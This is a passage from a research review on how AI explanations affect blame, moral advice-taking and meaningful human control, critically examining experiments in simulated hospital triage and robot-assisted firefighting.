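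Explanations might also affect whom people blame. Some scholars hope that explainable systems will keep humans responsible, as the tracing condition requires. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explanations change onlookers' judgements in line with this hope. In their first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI rejects. Depending on the version, the AI gives no explanation, cites Taylor's lack of experience, or cites the fact that Taylor is a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

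The ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to anyone's share of the blame. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. Differences between the three versions accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and 1% for the AI.

A second study, with 406 people, set the case in a hospital. An AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient although she has symptoms of a heart attack, and after eight hours she either gets medication or dies. The sexist explanation again raised blame for the developer, while Taylor's death mainly raised blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, so they blame developers for how the system reasons, and users for adopting it and for what happens to patients. Some participants wouldn't blame the AI at all because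 they thought a machine isn't something one can blame.

Lima and colleagues planned their samples to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so an ordinary explanation might still shift blame a little. They also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. The safest reading is that an explanation changes blame when it reveals something blameworthy. The hope that explaining a decision will by itself make onlookers hold the human parties to account therefore looks too simple. An organisation that expects its system's reasons to look bad also has a motive to hide them.

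Blame from onlookers also differs from the responsibility felt by a person who shares the decision. Feeling responsible can change what that person does. Participants in the firefighting experiment gave responsibility as a reason for overriding the robot, but readers of Taylor's case had no decision to take over.

The machine's role also seems to matter. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans for upholding moral rules that somebody else had already set, apparently because people suspect humans, but mostly not machines, of ulterior motives. The triage agent could fairly be described as having this role, since it applies the doctor's own stated values. Participants might then forgive it for sending a sicker patient to the ward because it was following instructions, even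 though the instructions were the problem. A study that compares explanation types should therefore describe the agent's role in the same words to every group.

### When the machine gives moral advice

In all these cases the machine has already decided. An adviser, by contrast, gives its reasons before people decide, when the reasons could still change the outcome. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) found that people thought better of both human and robot advisers who favoured the common good over one person's life. Because the recommendation itself affects how people judge an adviser, researchers who compare reasons must keep it constant.

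Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, asked 767 Americans whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued both for and against the sacrifice when the researchers asked it several times, and participants read one of its arguments before answering. The advice moved their judgements in its direction, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

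The same three researchers then tested whether the reasons given with advice made people more likely to follow it. In *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), they report that people followed advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. This was also true when participants believed that the advice came from a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

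If that is right, better wording won't solve the problem with explanations. A doctor with one bed and two patients may be relieved that the agent has an opinion and adopt it regardless of the reasons given. Any study of explanation types in an advisory role therefore needs two control groups, one that sees the recommendation without an explanation and one that sees no recommendation. Without the group that sees no recommendation, researchers could find that all explanation types perform alike and miss that the recommendation itself changed everyone's decisions.

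The result doesn't contradict Phillips and Malle, because they measured what people thought of a robot after it had acted. Reasons may improve people's opinion of a machine without affecting whether they follow its advice. Researchers who record only trust, or only agreement, would miss this. People may also say they distrust a machine's morals, as cadets did in the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, but agree with its advice for their own reasons.

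Reasons have more opportunity to influence people in a conversation than in a single message. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 university students discussed in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Thirty-one groups had only students. In the other 62, the third member was secretly an AI agent based on GPT-5, which either supported the others and sought consensus or questioned what they said.

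Students with the supportive agent more often gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged the claims' limits. The questioning agent modestly widened the range of values that came up. But students' final choices depended mainly on their initial positions, and the type of group made little difference.

Advice shifted judgements in Krügel and colleagues' experiments but mostly failed to shift the students' judgements. Krügel and colleagues' participants saw the advice before they had taken a position, while the students already had opinions that they could defend in front of others. That may explain the difference, though the dilemmas and the measures differed too. If so, the common practice in reliance research of having people decide before they see the advice could make them harder to sway than a doctor who sees the recommendation first. The students also didn't know that they were talking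 to a machine, so the experiment can't show how people weigh reasons from an agent they know is a machine.

### Whether people do what they say

Moral psychologists have argued for years about whether answers to written dilemmas predict conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared the two. They showed participants two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five mice would soon get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants weren't told this until afterwards. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

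Of the people who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined the situation. People were about twice as likely to refuse in the imagined version. The participants with real mice had also answered a set of standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of their feelings about the decision, such as discomfort.

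Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected in a published commentary that Bostyn and colleagues had misunderstood the purpose of such dilemmas. Researchers use them mainly to study how people think about moral conflicts, and they can be useful for that without predicting behaviour. Another weakness of the comparison is that the standard dilemmas were about killing people and the real one was about hurting mice, which may partly explain the lack of correlation. The change of victim can't explain the difference between 84% and 66%, because both groups faced the same choice about mice. Most people in both groups would press the button, so the written version correctly predicted what the majority would choose, but not how large that majority would be.

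Virtual reality lets researchers stage dilemmas about human deaths without hurting anyone. In *Affective Basis of Judgment-Behavior Discrepancy in Virtual Experiences of Moral Dilemmas* (2014), Patil, Cogoni and colleagues gave the same people written and simulated versions of such dilemmas. Many participants sacrificed one person to save several in the simulation although they had rejected this on paper. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues also found that people were more willing to kill one person to save others in virtual reality than to endorse doing so in a written dilemma.

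These differences are in the same direction as the one in the mouse experiment, but some of them have other possible explanations. People in a simulation know that nobody will die, and may treat it as a game in which saving more characters earns a higher score. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, the size of the discrepancy depended on which version people saw first. Judging whether an action is acceptable is also a different task from choosing to do it, so someone can think it wrong to push a man off a bridge and push him anyway without holding inconsistent beliefs.

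For comparing explanation types, the shift in average answers matters least. Even if everyone is 18 percentage points more willing to act in reality, a contrastive explanation could still beat a feature attribution by the same margin in both settings. But the margin itself may change, and none of these comparisons varied the explanation. There is good reason to expect a change, since written cases involve no time pressure and, as Binns and colleagues point out, their participants couldn't appeal or ask for a human review.

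Written cases still suit some questions well. Patients' relatives, journalists and members of the public usually learn of a triage decision as a story, after the fact. A written case can therefore capture more or less directly whether they think the decision is fair and whom they blame, though people with a personal stake may react more strongly. For these questions, the large samples and close control are advantages over a simulation with a few dozen participants.

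Written cases are of limited use for studying supervision. A doctor who shares triage with an agent has to notice that one of its many decisions needs attention, open the explanation in time, and take the case back before the bed is assigned to someone else. In a written case, researchers select the decision and show the explanation, and nothing changes until the participant answers. They can ask whether the participant would take control, but they can't observe when the participant would do so, or whether the participant would have looked at that patient at all.

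## Simulated hospital triage

In a simulation, participants choose which patient to look at next and whether to open an explanation. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, ran two such studies, set in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Van der Waa and colleagues worked with health professionals in November 2020. Van den Bosch and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, recruited people without medical training in February 2021 but did not publish their results until 2025.

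### Seven professionals and three team designs

Four of the seven professionals in the 2021 study had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each first triaged 16 patients alone. They then triaged new sets of 16 with an agent that gave advice, with an agent that took some of the patients itself (dynamic task allocation), and with an agent that decided everything (supervised autonomy), in that order. One person missed dynamic task allocation because of a technical problem.

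The professionals had guidelines based on real Dutch ones and were told to follow their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer. They thought aloud while working and also filled in questionnaires, including an adapted System Causability Scale. Van der Waa and colleagues used the questionnaire answers mainly as prompts for interviews and did not intend the questionnaires as standalone measures.

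After the solo round, the professionals rated how well the simulation matched reality, from 0 to 100. They gave its version of triage an average of 75.7 and its stressors, such as time pressure and scarce beds, an average of 76.4. Two people thought the patients arrived too fast. The scores are respectable, but they come from seven people. Because these people had not yet worked with an agent, their ratings support the realism of the triage but not that of the teamwork or the explanations.

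The professionals liked the advising agent because it did the calculations and left the decisions to them. They didn't know that its advice came from laypeople, who had sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited. They felt confirmed when the agent agreed with them, and many of these experienced professionals took disagreement as a sign to change their minds, because they assumed that its advice reflected what doctors generally decide. One said, "All those other doctors probably know best."

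Van der Waa and colleagues call this a potential automation bias. They are right to be cautious, because they don't report how often the professionals changed a decision or whether the changes made the decisions worse. The result is still worrying, since the professionals had instructions to be critical.

Dynamic task allocation felt faster, and all participants liked being able to overrule the agent's division of the patients. But most found it hard to keep an overview, because they could no longer use any bed the agent had filled. Supervised autonomy made all participants uncomfortable. The agent followed the values they had stated, but none felt that stating them gave them control, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions. This makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because it requires somebody who understands that others may hold them accountable.

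The fixed order weakens comparisons between the designs. Everyone reached supervised autonomy last, after three rounds of triage, so practice or tiredness may have affected what they thought of it. The paper's counts of who preferred which design also conflict:

- One passage reports that three of the seven preferred advice and that two others would ideally have combined it with dynamic task allocation.
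- Another reports that all of them preferred advice.
- A third reports that five ranked advice first and six liked supervised autonomy least, while the seventh favoured supervised autonomy on condition that people could overrule the agent.

Some of these may answer different questions, but "all" is hard to reconcile with the seventh person. It seems safe to conclude little more than that advice was the most popular design and supervised autonomy the least.

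### Explanations that people valued but seldom used

In interviews, all seven professionals called the explanations useful, and one said working without them would have been "very unpleasant". But the professionals had made little use of the explanations. With the advising agent, one complained that the text took too long to read, and another ignored the explanations, assuming that the agent represented other doctors. Under supervised autonomy, one of those who seldom read explanations said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." In dynamic task allocation, two people left patients with the agent without reading why it had kept them, because reading would have slowed the team down.

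Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the professionals "almost never" reviewed the explanations, but this is stronger than their interviews support. Under supervised autonomy, five of the seven said they read explanations, two only when they disagreed with the agent and three out of general curiosity, so "seldom" is a fairer summary. That summary also relies on what the professionals said, because the paper reports no log of which explanations they opened. Thinking aloud may also have changed their behaviour, if only by taking up time they could have spent reading explanations.

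The favourable ratings are weak evidence of how much professionals would use the explanations. For the advising agent, the professionals rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.38 out of 5 on average, only a little above neutral. Ratings also may not match behaviour. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin and an AI advised them on drug doses. How useful the physicians later rated each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. The sample was small, but *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* similarly reports that clinicians' ratings of explanations did not correlate with whether they followed the AI.

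Five of the professionals missed having the advising agent's survival figures when they moved on to dynamic task allocation, and they missed no other information as much. The researchers had not presented these figures as an explanation, but the five professionals thought of them as an explanation of the agent's reasoning. The figures are closer to a simple consequence explanation, since they forecast what may follow from each available decision.

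Van der Waa and colleagues had a different reason for proposing consequence explanations. The professionals felt in control when they could quickly see the effects of their actions, such as taking a patient back from the agent, but not when they gave instructions that took effect later. The researchers therefore proposed that agents explain the consequences of such instructions, perhaps by simulating them. A doctor could then see before the shift starts that the agent would send a severely ill patient to the ward under the stated values, and change the instructions.

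### Three ways to measure control

Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted to measure meaningful human control. Their 21 participants were 27 years old on average, had higher education and each played a physician. The hospital had three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and its intensive care unit could not take all the severely ill patients who arrived. Everyone first triaged 16 patients alone and then worked under the three team designs in random order. This time the researchers warned participants that the agent's advice might contain errors.

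They divided control into three components and found a way to score each:

| Component | How they scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control: the person feels in control | Ratings of four statements, for example about overview and time pressure, and contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | No significant difference between conditions on either score |
| Normative control: the team follows external guidelines | Share of decisions that a medical expert had judged compliant in advance | 54% overall; highest with dynamic task allocation, then advice |
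| Moral control: the team follows the person's own values | Each decision scores +1, 0 or −1 for agreement with the values the person stated, averaged over 16 patients | Close to zero in every condition |

**Subjective control.** Neither ratings of control nor contentment differed significantly between conditions, although according to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control with advice or dynamic task allocation. The paper also concludes that the subjective measures were sensitive to team design, citing differences in how likeable, believable and morally burdensome participants found the work.

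The study had about 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how much control they felt they had. The health professionals had described such a difference in their interviews. The questions may also have measured control poorly. One statement was that participants' decisions had led to a good distribution of care, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no control over the agent could agree with it.

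**Normative control.** An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience judged beforehand which of intensive care, the ward and home treatment would comply with the guidelines for each of the 64 patients. Decisions complied most often under dynamic task allocation and least often when participants worked alone, though supervised autonomy did not differ significantly from working alone.

Van den Bosch and colleagues admit that a team can comply by accident. Someone who assigned patients at random would comply a third of the time if the nurse had approved one option per patient, and two thirds of the time if the nurse had approved two. It is hard to tell whether 54% is good without knowing how many options the nurse approved. The result for supervised autonomy shows even more clearly that compliance is a poor measure of normative control. If it were a good one, people who made every decision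 themselves would have had about as much control as people who made none.

The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. If only intensive care counted as compliant for a patient and all three beds were full, the participant could not comply. A participant might also send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save a bed for someone sicker, which would count as a violation even though the instructions were to do good for as many people as possible. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants reasoned this way, but they can't confirm it from their data.

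Each condition also had its own set of 16 patients. The sets were similar but not identical, so some of the difference between team designs may come from the patients.

**Moral control.** After the solo round, participants stated whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce intensive care bed, and in which direction. If a participant gives priority to married people with children, for example, putting such a patient in intensive care scores +1, the ward scores 0 and home treatment scores −1.

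The averages ranged from −0.22 to 0.12. The average for supervised autonomy, −0.14, is the most informative because the agent made every decision in that condition using a rule that included the participant's stated values. A measure that worked should have given this agent a clearly positive score. Symptoms counted for much more than values in the rule. They contributed between 1 and 3 points, while the four social factors together could add or subtract at most 0.8.

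Van den Bosch and colleagues mostly blame the way they asked about values, since a few direct questions don't prompt deep reflection. The scoring also seems flawed. If a participant sends home a married parent with mild symptoms, the decision scores −1, even though the participant said marriage should count only when intensive care beds are scarce and this patient didn't need one. A better score would include only choices between patients with similar medical needs.

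Even with better scoring, four stated preferences would be a crude model of a person's values. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should get a donated kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or gave a factor more weight at some levels than at others. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgements. A doctor who thinks age should matter only above 80, or children only if they are young, can't express that by answering "more" or "less".

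A single round of questions is also a problem, because people's answers can change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants gave an answer other than their usual one about 10–18% of the time for pairs of patients on whom people disagreed, but hardly ever for easy pairs. Stated values are therefore least stable in the cases that make a task morally salient, and an agent that follows last week's answers may no longer be following the doctor's values.

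### Moral load

Van den Bosch and colleagues also measured moral load, which they define as the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated four statements, such as that they had felt responsible for the patients or uncomfortable with some of their choices. Moral load was lower under supervised autonomy than in each of the other conditions, which did not differ from one another.

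This result follows partly from how the questions were written. Three of the four statements are about choices the participant made, and under supervised autonomy the agent made all the choices. It's also unclear whether a low moral load is good, because it might mean either that the agent had relieved people of a burden or that they had stopped thinking of the patients as their concern. Participants liked supervised autonomy least, and several said they felt less involved, which fits the second possibility better. In the 2021 study, the same group of researchers used nearly the same four statements in the questionnaire about control, so they had not settled what these answers measure.

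### Why the studies can't rank explanation types

In the 2021 study, each team design used a different mix of explanations. The advising agent offered confidence explanations, feature attributions and contrastive explanations. Dynamic task allocation had no confidence explanations, and supervised autonomy had only feature attributions. The designs also differed in who decided, how the agent worked, what the screen showed and when in the session each design was used. If people had read more explanations under one design, any of these differences could have been the reason.

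The researchers showed the professionals screenshots of the explanations and asked about each type separately. But for the advising agent, the only design with all three types, the paper gives only the combined average of 3.38. Separate averages would have been interesting, though seven people are too few for firm conclusions.

The 2025 study is better controlled, but it varied team design and did not measure whether people read or understood an explanation. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that explanations could help people feel connected to a highly autonomous agent. Their experiment gives a reason to test this idea but no evidence for it.

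### Why the explanations went unread

The professionals' comments fit at least four accounts of why they read so little, and each account calls for a different remedy.

**Poor presentation** is the easiest problem to fix. Several professionals disliked the long texts and suggested visual explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted which students would drop out of university after seeing the same feature weights in different formats. Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time people took over their final decision, and a text quadrupled it. In *Less or More* (2025), people also acted faster with structured explanations than with unstructured ones, but they were fastest with no explanation.

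A shorter format would therefore probably have saved the triage professionals time. Texts took longest to read, and among Spillner and colleagues' participants without experience of AI, they were also the most persuasive, whether or not the AI was right. Those participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 73% of the time after seeing texts, almost as often as they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (77%).

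The reason the professionals gave most often was **too little time**. Two clinicians who thought aloud in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* spent an average of 17 seconds on the explanation type they read fastest and over 30 seconds on the slowest. At that rate, reading one explanation for each of 16 patients would take from about four and a half minutes to over eight minutes, while untreated patients got worse. In a survey reported in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, a doctor wrote that there was not enough time to check explanations during a colonoscopy.

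However, most of the triage professionals said they could cope with the time pressure when they worked with the advising agent, and they found time for its survival figures. A study in Vienna also suggests that more time may not be enough. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, had 32 physicians estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, see a computer's estimate, and then revise their own. They measured the computer's influence as:

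Weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Weight on advice is how far a physician moves toward the computer's advice, as a fraction of the initial gap. A physician who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and moves to 50% has a weight of 10 / 30 = 0.33. For some patients, a graphic showed which factors had supposedly influenced the computer. The median weight was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it, but the difference was not significant. The physicians had four hours and typically finished in three, so they could have spent longer on the graphics. They remembered trusting the system that gave explanations more, at 7 out of 10 compared with 4.

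That extra trust was undeserved, because both systems gave the same estimates and the researchers had filled the graphic with random values. The experiment shows that people can think better of a system because it provides an explanation, even when the explanation contains no real information and doesn't affect their decisions. It's unclear whether the physicians studied the graphic and dismissed it or barely looked at it.

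Van der Waa and colleagues point out that too much trust would make the problem circular. Explanations are supposed to correct excessive trust, but people who trust the agent too much see no reason to read them. The professional who skipped the explanations because the agent represented other doctors is an example.

In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) gave some participants in a similar pandemic task an agent that gave biased advice. Their exploratory data suggest that people may not have enough control to correct such a bias. According to *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the same question, the agents gave no explanations. This work therefore supports the claim that people trust triage agents too much, but not the claim that excessive trust stops them from reading explanations.

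A more charitable account is that people had little need for explanations. In the 2021 study, people most often asked for an explanation when the agent's decision differed from their own. Similarly, Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion and explanation when the AI agreed with their first answer. In the same study, 87% of participants missed an instruction hidden in one explanation to test attention, and the AI had agreed with everyone who missed it. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* likewise reports that explanations of AI diagnoses improved patients' satisfaction when the AI was making errors, but often made no difference at other times.

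If this account is right, people should turn to explanations when advice looks wrong. Nagendran and colleagues could test this because some of their AI's recommendations were unsafe. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704 when it was safe), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

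Skipping the explanation when you agree with the agent is a sensible way to save time, but it can hide a moral problem. A triage doctor who would have put the nurse in intensive care on medical grounds, and so skips the explanation, never learns that parenthood was the deciding factor for the agent.

The interviews seem to fit best with the view that professionals skipped explanations because they had little time and felt little need for them. They mostly opened explanations when something surprised them, and they made time for survival figures that bore directly on their patient. Excessive trust is harder to rule out, because it also leads people to skip explanations when the agent seems right. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know whether the agent deserved the trust, and there may be no agreed answer about who should get the last intensive care bed.

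## Simulated firefighting: a direct comparison of explanation types

Unlike the 2021 triage study, the firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues varied the type of explanation separately from the division of work. They gave each of 72 people one of three types of explanation, had everyone supervise two robots that kept different shares of the decisions, and recorded how often people took a decision back. People took decisions back more often when the robot described what might happen next. This is good evidence that the type of explanation can change what people do in a situated moral task, but much weaker evidence that they supervised the robots better.

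### The building, the robots and the messages

The simulation shows a burning office floor with 14 rooms from above. Verhagen and colleagues based it on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot. The simulated robot searches the rooms and puts out fires while the participant watches and exchanges messages with it. The building can burn for 150 minutes of game time before it collapses, which takes 15 real minutes. Four kinds of decisions come up:

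- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate the injured person first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone with critical injuries

The last of these is the clearest moral conflict because it sets the firefighters' safety against the victim's life. The study uses dynamic task allocation. For each decision, the robot announces whether it will decide or leave the choice to the participant, who can change this with a button.

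Participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34 years old. Everyone did one task with each robot, and the researchers varied the order of the robots and tasks so that practice would not favour either robot. Every message described the situation, the options, who would decide, and how morally sensitive the robot predicted the decision to be. One group of 24 got nothing more. A second group of 24 also got a chart of feature contributions, which is a feature attribution. The third group got the possible good and bad consequences of both options instead, in a similar layout. For a rescue, the two additions might look like this (the wording and figures are illustrations):

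- **Feature contributions:** "Average sensitivity 4.0; high temperature, +0.6; victim far from the fire source, +0.2; 40 minutes left, −0.3."
- **Consequences:** "Send firefighters in: the victim may survive, but the firefighters may get hurt. Keep them out: the firefighters stay safe, but the victim may die."

### How the robots recognised a moral decision

To predict moral sensitivity, Verhagen and colleagues first asked expert firefighters which features of a situation matter. They then had 54 people rate written situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely), and fitted a formula to the ratings for each of the four decisions. The one for rescuing a critically injured victim is:

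Moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the fire source

Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold, and the victim is far from the fire source. The sensitivity is then 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47.

The less autonomous robot passes a decision to the participant if its sensitivity is above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot does so only above 5.0. The researchers chose these limits to lie on either side of 4.2. At that level of sensitivity, the survey respondents' comfort with a robot making the decision turned from positive to negative on average. With the same temperature and distance, a rescue decision moves past all three values as time runs out:

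| Minutes until collapse | Moral sensitivity | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.97 | Asks the participant | Decides |
| 40 | 4.47 | Asks the participant | Decides, although the sensitivity is above 4.2 |
| 28 | 5.07 | Asks the participant | Asks the participant |

The middle row shows the kind of decision that a good supervisor should take back, according to the researchers' standard.

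The formulas predict how sensitive people will say a decision is, and some of the results are odd. A victim close to the fire source lowers the predicted sensitivity of the rescue decision. When the team considers switching tactics, not knowing how many people are inside adds 3.74 points, while knowing that there are several adds 4.65. Verhagen and colleagues concede that there is no true answer to when a decision should go to a person, but say their limits at least come from human judgements. The limits are a sensible way to decide when a robot should ask for help, but they work less well for marking participants' choices as right or wrong, because 4.2 is only the point where the average respondent felt neither comfortable nor uncomfortable.

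### More decisions taken back

| Measure | Difference between explanations | More autonomous robot, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability | Not significant | Not significant |
| Trust in the robot's morality | Not significant | Lower (5.44 and 5.81 out of 7) |
| Stated agreement with who decided | Not significant | Lower |
| Share of allocations left unchanged | Lowest with consequences | Lower |
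| Meaningful human control score | Not significant | Lower (46.9% and 50.6%) |

The fourth row contains the main finding about explanations. Verhagen and colleagues ranked all 144 scores (72 people with two robots each) from lowest to highest, so each group's average rank would be 72.5 if the explanation made no difference. The average rank was 59.0 for the consequence group, 78.1 for the feature group, and 80.3 for the group with no addition. The effect is noticeable but not large, since a score from the consequence group would be lower than one drawn from all 144 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

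Both differences from the consequence group were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The researchers don't mention correcting these two comparisons for multiple testing, and a correction would probably leave them close to the significance threshold. However, the researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would disagree more with a robot that explained consequences. They expected this only for the more autonomous robot, but found no significant evidence that the effect differed between robots.

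A second test gives a far more impressive p-value, and readers should mostly ignore it. Verhagen and colleagues sorted the decisions by whether the participant left the allocation alone, took the decision over or handed it to the robot, and compared the three groups (χ² = 27.90, p < 0.0001). They also report the strength of the association, a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a table with three rows and three columns, that is enough to work out how many decisions they counted:

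Number of decisions = χ² ÷ (2 × V²) = 27.90 ÷ (2 × 0.086²) ≈ 1,900

With 72 participants, this comes to about 26 decisions each. The test assumes that decisions are independent, but ten decisions taken back by one cautious person aren't ten separate pieces of evidence about an explanation. The comparison of ranks avoids this problem because it uses one score per person for each robot. The finding therefore still holds, but with a p-value nearer to 0.05 than to 0.0001.

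With the more autonomous robot, the consequence group intervened more often once the sensitivity passed 4.1, while the rates in the other two groups stayed flat. This is encouraging because it suggests that people were responding to the stakes rather than taking over at random. But Verhagen and colleagues saw this pattern in a graph where each point represents about 25 decisions, and they report no test of it.

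Even so, participants mostly left sensitive decisions with the robot. Across all three groups, they took back only 27% of the decisions scoring 4.2 or higher that the more autonomous robot had kept. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people struggled to act on their responsibility. That may be true, but some participants may have been comfortable letting the robot decide. The graph has separate points for sensitivities of 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4, so many of these decisions were barely above the threshold. The researchers reply that moving the threshold would probably change their results very little. They are right about the main finding, which doesn't use the threshold, but the 27% depends on it.

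More worryingly, only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one passed them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. A supervisor who doesn't notice that a robot is making four out of five decisions falls well short of the understanding the tracing condition requires. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. This fits the results on trust and agreement, but fewer than a third of participants stated this preference.

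### A control score set by its weakest part

The researchers had predicted that consequence explanations would also raise meaningful human control, and found no significant effect (p = 0.17). How much this tells us depends on how they calculated the score. They measured five components and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1:

| Component | Measure |
|---|---|
| Operational control | Seven statements about matters such as overview, time pressure and discomfort |
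| Involvement | Questions about the situation, asked while the task was paused |
| Understanding of the robot | Questions about the robot, asked during the same pauses |
| Interaction with the robot | Share of allocations that the participant handled correctly, according to the sensitivity limits |
| Understanding of responsibility | Ratings of how responsible the participant and the robot were for bad outcomes |

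The control score is the lowest of the five. The numbers below are invented, but they show what this does:

| | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding of the robot | Interaction | Responsibility | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | **0.45** |
| Much better interaction | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.45** |
| Everything perfect except understanding of the robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.45** |
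| Better understanding of the robot only | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | **0.50** |

An explanation could nearly double the quality of someone's interventions without changing the score, as in the second row. Improving the weakest component raises the score only until another component becomes the weakest. In the last row, for example, understanding improves by 0.20 but the score rises by only 0.05.

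This method is called the cascade approach, and its developers applied it to automated driving. One of their cases is an inattentive driver who has trouble taking back control of the car. Taking the minimum makes sense there because strength in one component doesn't make up for weakness in another. A driver who understands the car perfectly still can't control it without watching the road.

The firefighting experiment's version of the cascade approach goes back to a discussion with five experts, described in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). The experts came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, and all had published on meaningful human control. In an online session of about 90 minutes, most of them called the approach valuable for measuring the tracing condition, and none knew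 a better way to quantify it. Some thought it missed aspects of tracing, and one pointed out that researchers can study the condition without quantifying it. A single discussion can show that specialists find the method defensible, but it can't establish that the method measures control.

The experts also advised researchers to aim for the highest possible score instead of setting a pass mark, and to look at all the component scores, because combining them loses information. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate this with two operators. In the original method, the scores come in four steps, and each step carries forward the lowest value so far. An overloaded operator gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, while an inexperienced one gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator looks worse, but may only be unable to intervene in time. The inexperienced one may be weak at understanding the robot, interacting with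 it and understanding their own responsibility, which would take longer to fix.

The 2025 experiment followed this advice only in part. Verhagen and colleagues report how often each component was the lowest, but not each component's average for each explanation type, which would have shown directly what explaining consequences improved. Interaction with the robot was the lowest component in 4% of cases with consequences, 10% with feature contributions and 16% with neither. Operational control was the lowest in 24%, 17% and 16% respectively. The researchers infer that people who read about consequences intervened better but had more to cope with. This is plausible, but the percentages for interaction correspond to only about two, five and eight cases.

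### Questions asked in the middle of a task

Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest component, in 39% of cases, so it had the most influence on the control scores. Verhagen and colleagues measured it with a technique for testing *situation awareness*, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They paused each task after five and ten minutes and asked the participant eight multiple-choice questions each time, four about the situation and four about the robot.

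The technique has advantages for moral tasks. It tests what people know while they are working, rather than how well informed they feel afterwards. Researchers can also score answers to many of the questions, such as how long the building will stand or where the fire started, without deciding what was morally right.

The particular questions about the robots were poorly suited to comparing explanations, though. Of the eleven in the paper's appendix, six are about which victim a robot had found in which office. No explanation of a rescue decision could help someone remember that a man with mild injuries was in office 07. Another four are about when the robot keeps a decision or passes it on. This depends on the predicted sensitivity, which appeared in the messages to all three groups. The explanations could therefore make little difference to the component that most often set the control score.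 The experiment doesn't show that explanation types have no effect on control, because an effect could hardly have shown up in that score.

Three other components have problems of their own:

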